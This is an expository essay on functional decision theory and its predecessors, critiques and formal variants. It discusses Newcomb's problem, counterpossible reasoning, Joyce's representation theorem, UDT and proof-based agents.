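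By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the view that a person should follow a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. Someone who leaves the $1,000 in a transparent box passes this test, since without the commitment she would have found the other box empty. Someone who refuses to pay after a blackmail letter arrives seems to fail it, because refusing costs her $1,000,000 and without the commitment she would have paid $1,000. FDT still recommends refusing, so it goes further than Gauthier's later view.

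Greene restates Gauthier's idea as the rule that if following a plan maximises expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should later do what the plan requires. The best plan before the prediction is to take one box, but the best plan between the prediction and the choice is to take both. Another difficulty is therefore that Gauthier's rule does not specify which time counts.

In Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice", set out in a 1990 book, the relevant time is when the agent actually resolves on a plan. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* directly addresses Gauthier's argument. A resolute chooser who hears about the predictor early enough resolves to take one box and does so, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If she first hears about the predictor when the boxes are in front of her, she has made no resolution and takes both. As Greene points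 out, she has no warning in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, so McClennen's theory agrees with CDT there.

Justin Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's version instead. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, he argues that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT, and proposes asking which better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. His approach should favour one-boxing with transparent boxes, at least if the agent had her disposition in time to affect the prediction. The writer Gary Drescher objected that Fisher's agent takes both boxes if the predictor acted before she was born, though one of Fisher's defenders answered that the paper had already dealt with this. An FDT agent takes one box even then, because her decision function returns the same output regardless of when the prediction was made.

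### Cohesive and reflexive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham removed the need for an actual resolution. He was responding to a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, faster and faster, over two minutes. Together the pieces are worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts all of them and ends up with −9, though she could have stopped after a hundred and kept both Eden and most of the apple.

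Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's inability to bind herself, not the decision theory she followed. Meacham thought this changed the subject. Eve would do better if she could bind herself, but then she would be in a different situation, and some decision rules avoid the disaster in the situation she is actually in. His example was "cohesive decision theory", on which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do. She considers every comprehensive strategy, *CS*, meaning a rule that picks an act for each decision problem she could face, and follows the one with the highest value of

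$$\mathrm{CoEU}(CS)=\sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\cdot iu(w_i)$$

The *w*'s are the ways the world could be. The function *iu* gives their value to her at the start, and *ic* gives her initial credences, which Meacham suggests reading as the probabilities she ought to have with no evidence. The colon can be read as supposing the strategy either causally or evidentially. New evidence never changes which strategy is best, but it can affect what she does, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. UDT has the same structure.

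On the evidential version of Meacham's theory, the agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see that both boxes are full. Meacham gave this in a footnote as an example of the theory's counterintuitive consequences. He thought such rules looked more attractive once philosophers stopped excusing CDT and EDT, but he allowed that some form of standard decision theory might still be the most plausible. He had published a close relative of FDT in a good journal without urging readers to accept it.

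In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) instead kept CDT and changed its account of what causes what. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but had come to find the two-boxers' usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, self-pitying and wrong.

Spohn explains his alternative with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay someone $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. She gets the money for the intention alone, so by noon she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, she will find it hard to form the intention. Spohn argues that if she really makes up her mind before midnight, a single state of mind causes both the scan result and the drinking. She should judge that state by all its effects, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of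 illness, so she should decide to drink and then do it.

Newcomb's problem works the same way if the agent's decision causes both her act and the prediction. CDT itself then recommends taking one box, without any backward causation. This requires the decision to exist before the predictor acts, even if the agent hears of the problem only afterwards. Spohn concedes that this may be a weak point. He answers that deliberating sometimes reveals a commitment the agent already had, much as people believe that no polar bears live in Africa without having considered the question. His argument concerns an opaque box, and it would extend to transparent ones only if the agent had settled on one-boxing before she looked inside.

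| Theory | What it evaluates | Transparent boxes, both full |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's rational dispositions | Dispositions | Take one |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Plans the agent has resolved on | Take one if she resolved to beforehand, otherwise both |
| Fisher's disposition-based theory | Dispositions | By implication, take one if the disposition came before the prediction |
| Meacham's cohesive theory, evidential version | Strategies covering every decision problem | Take one |
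| Spohn's reflexive version of CDT | Acts, with the decision as a cause of the prediction | By implication, take one only if she decided before looking |
| FDT | Outputs of the agent's decision function | Take one |

As the table shows, less of FDT was new than the paper's title suggested. Philosophers had already defended its verdict on the transparent boxes and worked out a theory that chooses whole strategies without updating. Yudkowsky and Soares's main addition was subjunctive dependence, which holds no matter when the predictor acted. A paper for philosophers could have concentrated on that.

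### Greene's interest in the theory

Greene is the best example of a philosopher who saw that FDT belonged among success-first theories. He had been working on the connection between rationality and success since at least *Rationality and Success* (2013), his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers. In a 2018 chapter for a Cambridge University Press volume on Newcomb's problem, edited by Arif Ahmed, he wrote that many theorists viewed success-first theories with "deep suspicion", partly because nobody had developed the general idea much beyond slogans. He tried to justify that idea in the chapter.

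He treats a decision problem as an imagined experiment. As in a drug trial, the experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever that thing cannot influence, and compares average results. If she varies the agents' acts, the predictions stay the same and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If she varies the agents' decision theories, the predictions change too, and agents whose theory recommends one box get about $1,000,000 while the others get about $1,000. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about causation but disagree about which variable to test.

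In the smoking lesion case, by contrast, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects who has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking. Greene therefore sets two basic tests for a success-first theory, which must recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case.

Meacham's theory has trouble passing both. Its evidential version fails the lesion test. Its causal version passes, but its advice in Newcomb's problem then depends on how likely the agent would have thought it, before she had any evidence, that she was living before the prediction. Call this probability *r*, and suppose the predictor hardly ever errs. A one-boxing strategy gains her $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses her $1,000 if it is already past. It is better only if

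$$r\times 999{,}000 > (1-r)\times 1{,}000, \quad\text{that is, if } r>0.001$$

Greene thinks such probabilities may be impossible to specify. Even if an agent had one, moving the prediction to an earlier date could lower *r* below the threshold and change what she ought to do.

At this point he suggests that FDT, which he knew from manuscripts, "might" solve the problem because it relies on logical counterfactuals about the output of a decision function, not on causation and time. A footnote adds that the motivations for FDT seem to match those for cohesive decision theory perfectly, and that experiments like his are the best way to find out whether FDT works as claimed, but he does not carry them out. He finds none of the theories he does assess, those of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, entirely satisfactory. His acknowledgements thank both Soares and Levinstein, so MIRI was able to have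 some dialogue with philosophers.

Greene's framework would give FDT less than its supporters want. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can causally affect the prediction. Greene says an experiment on such a case tests whatever produced the agent and shows nothing about whether her decisions are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would count the case as another success for FDT.

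### An umbrella for several theories

Running Greene's experiments on FDT would require knowing exactly which theory to test. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, wrote in a comment on MacAskill's critique that FDT was, as Demski understood it, an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories, meant to illustrate the critical points without making too many commitments. Its vagueness was therefore partly deliberate. Demski thought UDT was a more concrete example for MacAskill's purposes.

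The name "FDT" was partly for philosophers' benefit. According to explanations on LessWrong, "UDT" had become ambiguous because people had used it for so many approaches. "FDT" would name the central cluster, and its formula, which resembles CDT's, would be easier to explain to working decision theorists. This complicates Bensinger's account, because MIRI had thought about how to reach philosophers. But it gave them a general approach, and a referee needs a theory specific enough to refute. If a critic finds a fault in one version, a defender can always say that another was intended.

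The originators also disagreed about a basic question, how an agent should reason about counterpossibles. In an email that Bensinger posted, Soares said that Wei Dai did not endorse the paper's emphasis on using causal graphs for this, and recalled that this was one reason Dai had declined to be a co-author. Dai preferred to treat "this source code outputs this policy" as a logical statement that the agent is unsure about, and to condition on it much as an EDT agent conditions on her act. Soares had tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to allow this.

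Dai gave much the same explanation. Conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant, and Dai knew of no compelling argument for the causal approach. Dai had also originally stated UDT in terms of conditioning, so readers who saw Dai's name on a paper that used causal graphs would wonder what had changed. The people who developed FDT were therefore repeating the old dispute between causal and evidential reasoning. Philosophers would have recognised it immediately, and it might have interested them more than the appearance of agreement did.

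### Offering puzzles instead of a solution

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai argued that MIRI may have "mispositioned" FDT by presenting it as a clear advance. Dai thought academic philosophers might have paid more attention to the claim that this line of thought had uncovered a set of new problems. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of them, and Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

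In one of the puzzles, a population made up mostly of UDT agents includes a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Agents meet at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. A UDT agent cooperates, since most of the others reason as she does and would defect if she did. A CDT agent defects. If the payoffs are those of the twin case and 99% of opponents cooperate, the UDT agent can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the CDT agent can expect 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. The CDT agents end up richer because they live among people who reject their theory. Someone who favours one-boxing because one-boxers get rich needs to explain why this result doesn't favour CDT.

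Another puzzle is about "indexical" values, which depend on who or where one is, such as caring about one's own welfare more than a copy's. A person about to be copied may want her copies to treat each other as equals, but after the copying, each copy has a selfish reason not to. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents have no indexical values, but people seem to have them.

A third is that a UDT agent has access to her own source code, so she can treat the correlation between her choice and someone else's as a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans can't inspect themselves this way, and it is unclear how they should reason about such correlations.

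Philosophers do reward people who find good puzzles. Kavka's toxin paper filled only four pages of *Analysis* in 1983, and Spohn was still building on it three decades later. *Cheating Death in Damascus* partly followed the same strategy by adding Death on Olympus to a problem that philosophers already found troubling, although Levinstein and Soares also included their solution. Whether Dai's version would have worked is guesswork. MIRI would also have had to give up its claim to have found a better theory than CDT and EDT, which was the point of the 2017 paper.

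### Being discussed and being believed

The earlier theories suggest how much better presentation could have achieved. Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham and Spohn were professional philosophers who knew the literature and published in the usual places. Fisher is a partial exception, since Schwarz cites his paper without a date or a journal. None of them persuaded most specialists, who still favoured taking both boxes in 2020, after all this work was available. If careful versions of the idea from their own colleagues didn't persuade decision theorists, poor writing and missing citations can hardly be the whole reason they rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's version.

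A defender of FDT can reply that it fixes faults in the earlier theories. McClennen's agent needs a warning and causal cohesive theory needs a probability that nobody can supply, while FDT needs neither. This is a fair answer to Greene's criticisms, but not to Parfit's. He objected to the inference from a good disposition to a rational act, and anyone who finds that inference invalid will object just as much when a decision function replaces the disposition.

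In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups FDT with Fisher's and Meacham's theories and objects to them together. He agrees that an agent who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. In his view, though, she then carries out a plan when the time comes and makes no decision. Against the claim that everyone should adopt a disposition to one-box in advance, he offers a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000 in a transparent box, and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque one only if she detects that the agent would take *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes from this demon, which leaves ordinary two-boxers with $1,001,000 and ordinary one-boxers with $1,000. Schwarz sees no way to say which disposition pays better without knowing which problem an agent is more likely to face.

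A class of undergraduates prompted Schwarz's post. Few of the one-boxers among them accepted EDT, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning also favoured one-boxing with transparent boxes. Schwarz used FDT and its relatives to make sense of his students' view, which he still thought was mistaken.

Philosophers give most theories this kind of attention and no more, and a theory can receive it without converting anyone. They devoted volumes of essays to Gauthier, and Parfit was still arguing with him fifteen years after *Morals by Agreement*. Meacham discussed Gauthier and McClennen as alternatives to standard decision theory, and Greene later discussed all three. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, links Spohn's paper to five later works, including one on how to design AI agents that act for approval.

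FDT has received the same on a smaller scale, in Greene's chapter, Schwarz's posts and a sentence in the Stanford Encyclopedia. It might have received more if Yudkowsky and Soares had presented it as the next step after Meacham. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* was better presented, and it persuaded neither MacAskill nor its own co-author Levinstein.

FDT has at least one partial convert in academia. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an Alignment Forum post, quotes a joke that FDT has almost no academic adherents. Its writer, "just barely, a published academic decision theorist", asks to be counted as one. The writer grants that FDT may be badly defined in places, but thinks well-defined variants can achieve what it attempted, and sketches one meant to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz found.

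## Whether the theory gives definite answers

Even FDT's one partial convert in academia grants that the theory may be badly defined in places. That would be as serious a problem for an engineer as for a philosopher. To build an FDT agent, an engineer would have to write code that works out what would happen if the agent's decision function returned something else. If nobody can say how to do that, the engineer can't build the agent, and arguing that philosophers were the wrong judges doesn't help FDT.

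In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill thought that without an account of this step, FDT was more a "promissory note" than a new decision theory. The June 2026 essay *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* calls FDT "a collection of suggestions". Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted the gap but described the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical".

### Supposing something impossible

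An FDT agent who will take one box must still suppose that her function returns "two-box", which is mathematically false. Schwarz raised several worries about such suppositions in *On Functional Decision Theory*, starting with how mathematicians handle them.

Mathematicians suppose falsehoods whenever they prove something by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together, add one, and conclude that the result would be a still larger prime. In such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if her function returned "two-box", box B would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars. MacAskill made a similar point about arithmetic. When he tried to imagine the closest world in which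 6288 + 1048 didn't equal 7336, he found himself imagining a world without atoms or electrons, which doesn't help an agent decide which boxes to take.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's two replies was that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. But those mathematicians don't yet know which of the two is impossible. An FDT agent who reliably takes one box may already know what her function returns, and she still has to consider what would follow if it returned something else.

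Their other, more convincing reply was that FDT agents need only a narrow range of impossible suppositions, mainly about how other people's predictions would differ, and that people handle these fairly well. Most people can follow the thought that if one working calculator had shown 3159, the other would have too, without concluding that atoms would vanish. They must be restricting what follows from the supposition. The graph in the FDT formula does something similar, because a change spreads only along the arrows, and no arrow leads to absurdities such as round squares. So the objection that everything follows from a falsehood fails for an agent who already has a graph. But there is still the question of how anyone decides where the arrows go.

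Schwarz also asked whether an agent who imagines the function returning a different act in today's problem should hold fixed the act it returns in next week's. If she shouldn't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples depends on whether an agent's later outputs change along with today's. Getting fit is worth the equivalent of $1,000,000 to her and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, say 36, but each trip she skips is worth $1,000. If her later outputs change along with today's, going is worth $1,000,000 and skipping is worth $36,000, so she should go. If her later outputs are fixed and she is going to skip all the other trips, going today costs her $1,000 and doesn't get her fit. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she goes, provided there are "no relevant differences" between today's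 decision and the later ones, but they have no rule for whether a difference such as rain or a sore knee is relevant. This objection stands, because an engineer would have to settle which differences are relevant before the program could give any advice about the gym, and the formula leaves that to whoever draws the graph.

Schwarz asked why the agent had to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents exist, and a predictor who studied one would have filled the box. This would give definite answers in many cases, but it would also give up what was new in FDT. If the agent's twin lives at the far end of the universe, she learns nothing about the twin by supposing that she herself is a different kind of person. She must also assume that the two have to change together, which is again an assumption about what a shared function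 would return.

### Joyce's theorem

Schwarz also worried that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood no longer has coherent probabilities. To be coherent, an agent who is certain of some statements must also be certain of whatever they logically imply. For example, an agent's function might return "one-box" as a consequence of its definition and elementary arithmetic. When she supposes that it returns "two-box", she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, because she could not calculate anything if she doubted that 0 and 1 are different numbers. She must then give "one-box" a probability of 1 because of the arithmetic and 0 because of her supposition.

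This undercuts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT. A representation theorem derives the rule "maximise expected utility" from conditions on a person's preferences, such as that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. Philosophers value such a theorem because the conditions look reasonable on their own, so they can justify the rule without relying on intuitions about particular cases.

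Joyce's theorem covers both EDT and CDT. He thought the two theories value prospects in the same way and differ only in the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should assess an act. In EDT she supposes she has learned that she will do it, and in CDT she traces its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that the theorem also applies to FDT, because FDT adds a third perspective and changes nothing else.

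But Joyce requires more of a perspective than coherence. An agent who supposes that she performs an act must be certain, on that supposition, that she performs it. FDT can fall far short of this requirement, as Yudkowsky and Soares's example of predicted blackmail shows. They imagine a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. If the agent's function returns "refuse" on reading a letter, she receives a letter with probability 0.0009, so she refuses with probability 0.0009, whereas Joyce's theorem requires a probability of 1.

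The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer might avoid this conflict. In that version the agent chooses a whole policy, and she can have the policy "refuse if a letter comes" whether or not one comes. The incoherence would remain, however, because her choice of policy is also the output of a fixed function.

Abram Demski, the MIRI researcher who described FDT as an umbrella term, answered the point about coherence in comments on MacAskill's note. He appealed to logical induction, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A reasoner who uses it need not be certain of everything that follows from what she knows, so she can be unsure what her own function returns and still have orderly probabilities. Demski considered this a substantial reply, but conceded that it had so far produced only a kind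 of *evidential* conditional, which gives the probability that the box is full given that the agent's function returns "one-box". This applies EDT's reasoning to functions, and Demski said it matches FDT in some problems but not in general. For example, if people whose functions return "smoke" tend to have the lesion, an agent who reasons this way will not smoke.

So Schwarz was right that the theorem does not carry over in the way Yudkowsky and Soares claimed. Joyce proved it for coherent probabilities, and FDT would need a new theorem for whatever replaces them. FDT could still be true without one, but it depends more than its rivals on verdicts about cases, and those verdicts are what the two sides disagree about.

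### Whether CDT has the same problem

Demski wrote that the difficulty of defining these suppositions would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but doubted that any could. Yudkowsky and Soares had also argued that rival theories had the same problem. They imagine a CDT agent who faces a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing, which means he is imagining that the perfect predictor made a mistake at exactly the moment when he chose.

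Schwarz answered in his referee report that a CDT agent who imagines taking one box can also imagine her decision function returning "one-box". Even if her function is a fixed mathematical object that could not have returned anything else, as defenders of FDT might object, she can suppose that her brain computed a different function at that moment, which is possible. The predictor would then be mistaken, which is strange but not contradictory unless the problem stipulates that error is logically impossible. CDT therefore doesn't need the kind of impossible suppositions that FDT needs.

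Causal decision theory (CDT) does need judgements that nobody has fully explained. On David Lewis's account, we find what would have happened if someone had acted differently by looking at the closest possible world where she did. If the world is deterministic, its past and its laws together settle what she does, so a world where she acts differently must have a different past or different laws. Lewis let the laws differ. A post on Schwarz's blog, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains that on this view the closest worlds where you make a bet that you actually declined contain a "miracle", a violation of our world's laws. How large a miracle is too large, and how to weigh it against other differences, is partly a matter of judgement. Pearl's version of CDT takes a causal graph as an input, much as FDT takes a logical one. Yudkowsky had pointed this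 out in his 2010 paper, and Demski concluded that the two theories relied equally on work still to be done.

CDT still has two advantages. A breach of physical law is logically possible, so an agent can suppose one and keep her probabilities coherent. And Pearl has methods for learning a causal graph from data, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have none for the logical arrows. CDT may not need Pearl's interventions either. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz finds three problems with basing decision theory on them and suggests that fixing these leads more or less back to the older theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms. If he is right, a defender of CDT can give up the "do" operator, whereas both papers on FDT use it to state their formula.

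Demski made a more ambitious argument that CDT faces the same problem. He argued that physics is mathematics, so supposing something about a physical event must ultimately mean supposing something about mathematics. Another commenter replied that physicists can describe a system by its state and the rule for how that state changes, and can then ask what would happen if the state suddenly became something else. The sudden change breaks the rule, but the question still has a definite answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

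Demski also made a more practical point, which still holds. Suppose a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which always makes the same move. The robot would probably find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers with no causal link. Ordinary methods for learning about causes might therefore produce some of FDT's arrows. Demski granted that this would happen by accident rather than on any principle, and so could not be relied on.

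### Predictors who do not copy the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares explain one-boxing by saying that the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function. MacAskill objected that most ways of predicting people don't use such a model. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Perhaps she knows how the agent has behaved before, or has painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. Her predictions need to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill argued that in most such cases FDT would treat the link between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, even though the intuition in favour of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

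Levinstein and Soares had already accepted this verdict for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Demski also accepted it and suggested that FDT's supporters never wanted to take one box in every problem that resembles Newcomb's. MacAskill replied that people who favour one box don't usually ask how the predictor works. That may be true, but nationality is a poor example for his argument. An English agent normally knows that she is English. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and no English person, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well.

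FDT has more trouble with a predictor who has watched the agent's earlier choices. Those choices were outputs of the same function, perhaps in very similar problems. If the agent imagines them changing along with today's output, the forecast changes too, and she should take one box. If she imagines them staying fixed, she should take both. FDT's answer to this version of Newcomb's problem therefore depends on Schwarz's question about outputs in other problems.

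Even a nationality-based prediction could depend slightly on the agent's reasoning. Demski imagined that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it shapes how they decide. If a Scot who read it imagines deciding differently, perhaps she should also imagine the other readers doing so, which would change the statistics the predictor relies on. It is unclear whether she should imagine this shift, or whether a shift in a tenth of the population would change the prediction.

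*Cheating Death in Damascus* has a broader rule for some of these cases. Death may look the agent up in an appointment book instead of running a copy of her algorithm. On this rule, if she thinks the book is reliable, its entry for her depends on her algorithm. But a predictor who goes by eye colour can also be reliable, and Levinstein and Soares say that nothing depends on the algorithm in that case. The difference seems to be that the book's entry would have been different if she had been going to decide differently. That is plausible, but it relies on the notion of dependence it was supposed to explain. Levinstein and Soares add that an agent can read some dependencies off her own conditional probabilities, and admit that they still need a general theory.

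Two of Levinstein and Soares's other cases show how much FDT's answer depends on the graph. In the murder lesion problem, which they take from Joyce, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Shooting and missing is worth −30, shooting and hitting is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. This description is complete enough for a CDT agent but not for an FDT agent, because a lesion has no effect on what a mathematical function returns. Levinstein and Soares therefore add that the lesion influences which algorithm a person has, and that each algorithm sometimes overrides FDT's advice. Where the advice does have an effect, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. They say that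 filling in the details differently can change the correct answer.

In the other case, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath consists in how one's decision function behaves, so an FDT agent who imagines pressing the button imagines being a psychopath and dying, and she refrains. In a footnote, they allow that psychopathy might instead bypass her reasoning and partly control her actions directly, like the lesion. The output of her decision function would then make no difference to whether she is a psychopath, and if she thought she probably wasn't one, she could end up pressing. They can fairly say that the original story was vague. But if FDT's advice depends on such details, it gives none to someone who doesn't know them, unless she can put probabilities on the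 different graphs, as Levinstein and Soares suggest in their notes.

### Sudden changes in the advice

MacAskill also argued that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a mere statistical regularity. In his example, a physical process like the smoking lesion makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. The process then gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor who reasons about the agent. At some point FDT switches to recommending one box, and he found it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference.

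MacAskill also gave a simpler example, in which a second agent inspects the process and fills the box according to what she sees. He expected FDT to recommend taking one box once this agent was involved. One commenter thought it would still recommend taking two, because the first agent's decision doesn't influence the process that the second inspects, and asked MacAskill, "are we making different graphs?" The commenter's verdict fits what Levinstein and Soares say about eye colour. Two informed readers drew different graphs for a simple case, which weakens FDT's claim to give definite answers.

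As for the gradual series, Demski replied that every decision theory has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse the advice. Whether this answers MacAskill depends on whether dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which the chance of a full box rises when the agent imagines her function returning "one-box" instead of "two-box". Then:

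$$\text{value of one-boxing}-\text{value of two-boxing}=d\times \$1{,}000{,}000-\$1{,}000$$

If *d* grows smoothly from 0 as the process becomes more like a predictor, the advice changes when *d* passes 0.001. This change is no odder than switching hotels when another becomes a penny cheaper, because the two options are worth the same at that point. An agent who is slightly wrong about where that point lies loses almost nothing.

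If dependence is all or nothing and the predictor is 99% accurate, *d* jumps from 0 to 0.98 when the process first counts as running her algorithm. A trivial physical change then moves the advantage of taking one box from −$1,000 to $979,000, and MacAskill's objection succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to treat dependence as a matter of degree, since they say that an imperfect model weakens the link without eliminating it. But an agent needs a value for *d* to use the equation, and they don't explain how to find one when the predictor's method is only loosely like her own.

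### When two systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill's deepest objection was that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. He imagined a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there use the sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the machine settles which description is right. A predictor's simulation might likewise count as running the agent's algorithm under one interpretation but not another, and whether FDT recommends taking one box or two would then depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

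Some philosophers of computation would agree with his premise. Schweizer argues in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* that carrying out a computation is something an observer ascribes to a physical system, rather than an intrinsic property of the system.

The calculator example is a weak objection to FDT, because on either interpretation the foreign machine's display depends on the sum. If 2 + 2 were 5, ours would show 5 and the foreign one would show −5. One commenter made a similar point about a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" where the agent outputs "two boxes". The agent can translate, and she only needs to know whether the simulation's output leads the predictor to fill the box. In a LessWrong discussion, *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate*, another commenter says that a good decision theory should recognise when two algorithms are functionally equivalent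 even if they work differently inside. FDT therefore doesn't need a unique answer about which algorithm a machine is running.

If physical processes can easily be interpreted as running an algorithm, the agent's algorithm may be linked to far too many of them. MacAskill suggested that some process in the US economy might happen to match it under some mapping. When the agent imagined her algorithm giving a different output, she would then also have to imagine a different economy, and the economic difference could outweigh everything relevant to her choice.

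The best-known reply to this sort of worry comes from David Chalmers, who developed it in the 1990s against the claim that even a rock implements every computation. The argument for that claim is that someone can always label the states a rock passes through as the steps of a program. Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if the parts of the program's state correspond to distinct parts of the system, and the system would still have moved to the state the program specifies if it had been in a different state or received a different input. A rock doesn't meet this condition for a complicated program, and the economy is very unlikely to meet it for a person's way of deciding. The condition relies on claims about what would have happened, but these are ordinary causal claims about physical systems.

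Chalmers's account removes the most absurd links, and the strongest form of the objection probably fails. But a single system can still implement several computations, and his account gives no measure of how similar two computations are. FDT needs such a measure whenever a predictor has only an approximate model of the agent, as nearly every predictor of human beings would. Demski thought that we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which physical systems can suffer. But we might learn from such facts which systems are conscious without learning how closely one person's decision varies with another's forecast.

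The June 2026 essay describes another puzzle. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until the game began, and who then defected. She would do best to defect too. But if she defects, the two seem to be running the same algorithm, in which case she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they seem to be running different ones. If she didn't know what the other player did, FDT would have a reasonable answer. She could assign a probability to their computing the same function and weigh her options accordingly. With the payoffs of the twin case, cooperating is better if that probability exceeds 0.001. But the essay's question is what she has most reason to do given all the facts, and FDT has no agreed answer to that.

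### Versions with exact rules

Some relatives of FDT avoid these difficulties by restricting the problems they cover. Demski's main reply to the charge of vagueness was that UDT is completely well defined for single-player games in extensive form. Such a game is a tree whose branches are chance events and the player's choices. Points that the player can't tell apart form an "information set", and she must make the same choice at all of them. A policy fixes one choice for each information set, so anyone can calculate its average payoff over the whole tree. UDT selects the policy with the highest average. The player could adopt any of the policies, so she never has to suppose anything impossible.

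The transparent boxes fit this form if the predictor runs a simulation. The simulated agent sees two full boxes and chooses, the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty, and the real agent then sees the result and chooses. The two agents' choices on seeing two full boxes belong to one information set, so any policy makes the same choice in both cases. This answers the claim that such theories never give definite advice. But whoever drew the tree had to decide that the two choices belonged together. If the predictor works from a rough sketch of the agent's character, the theory doesn't specify whether the sketch's "choice" belongs in the set. Demski acknowledged that the model also leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic.

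Proof-based agents don't need such a drawing. Suppose the agent and her situation are both computer programs, and the situation runs the agent's code wherever a predictor would simulate her. The agent considers the possible payoffs from highest to lowest. For each payoff, she looks for an act and a proof that the situation yields that payoff if her program returns that act. She performs the first act for which she finds a proof. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, she finds no proof for $1,001,000. She finds one for $1,000,000, because putting "one-box" wherever her program appears gives that result, so she takes one box. The logical link between her and the predictor is whatever she can prove from their code.

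The order of the search prevents a version of the problem Schwarz described. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so an agent could prove absurd things about acts it never performs. Suppose a worse design has to choose between $5 and $10. It takes the $5 if it can prove the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", and otherwise it takes the $10. If it could prove that sentence, it would take the $5, and the sentence would be true because the agent would never take the $10. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, if arithmetic can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable, then arithmetic can prove the sentence. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. The design that searches from the top avoids this because it acts on whatever it proves, so the "if" part always comes true.

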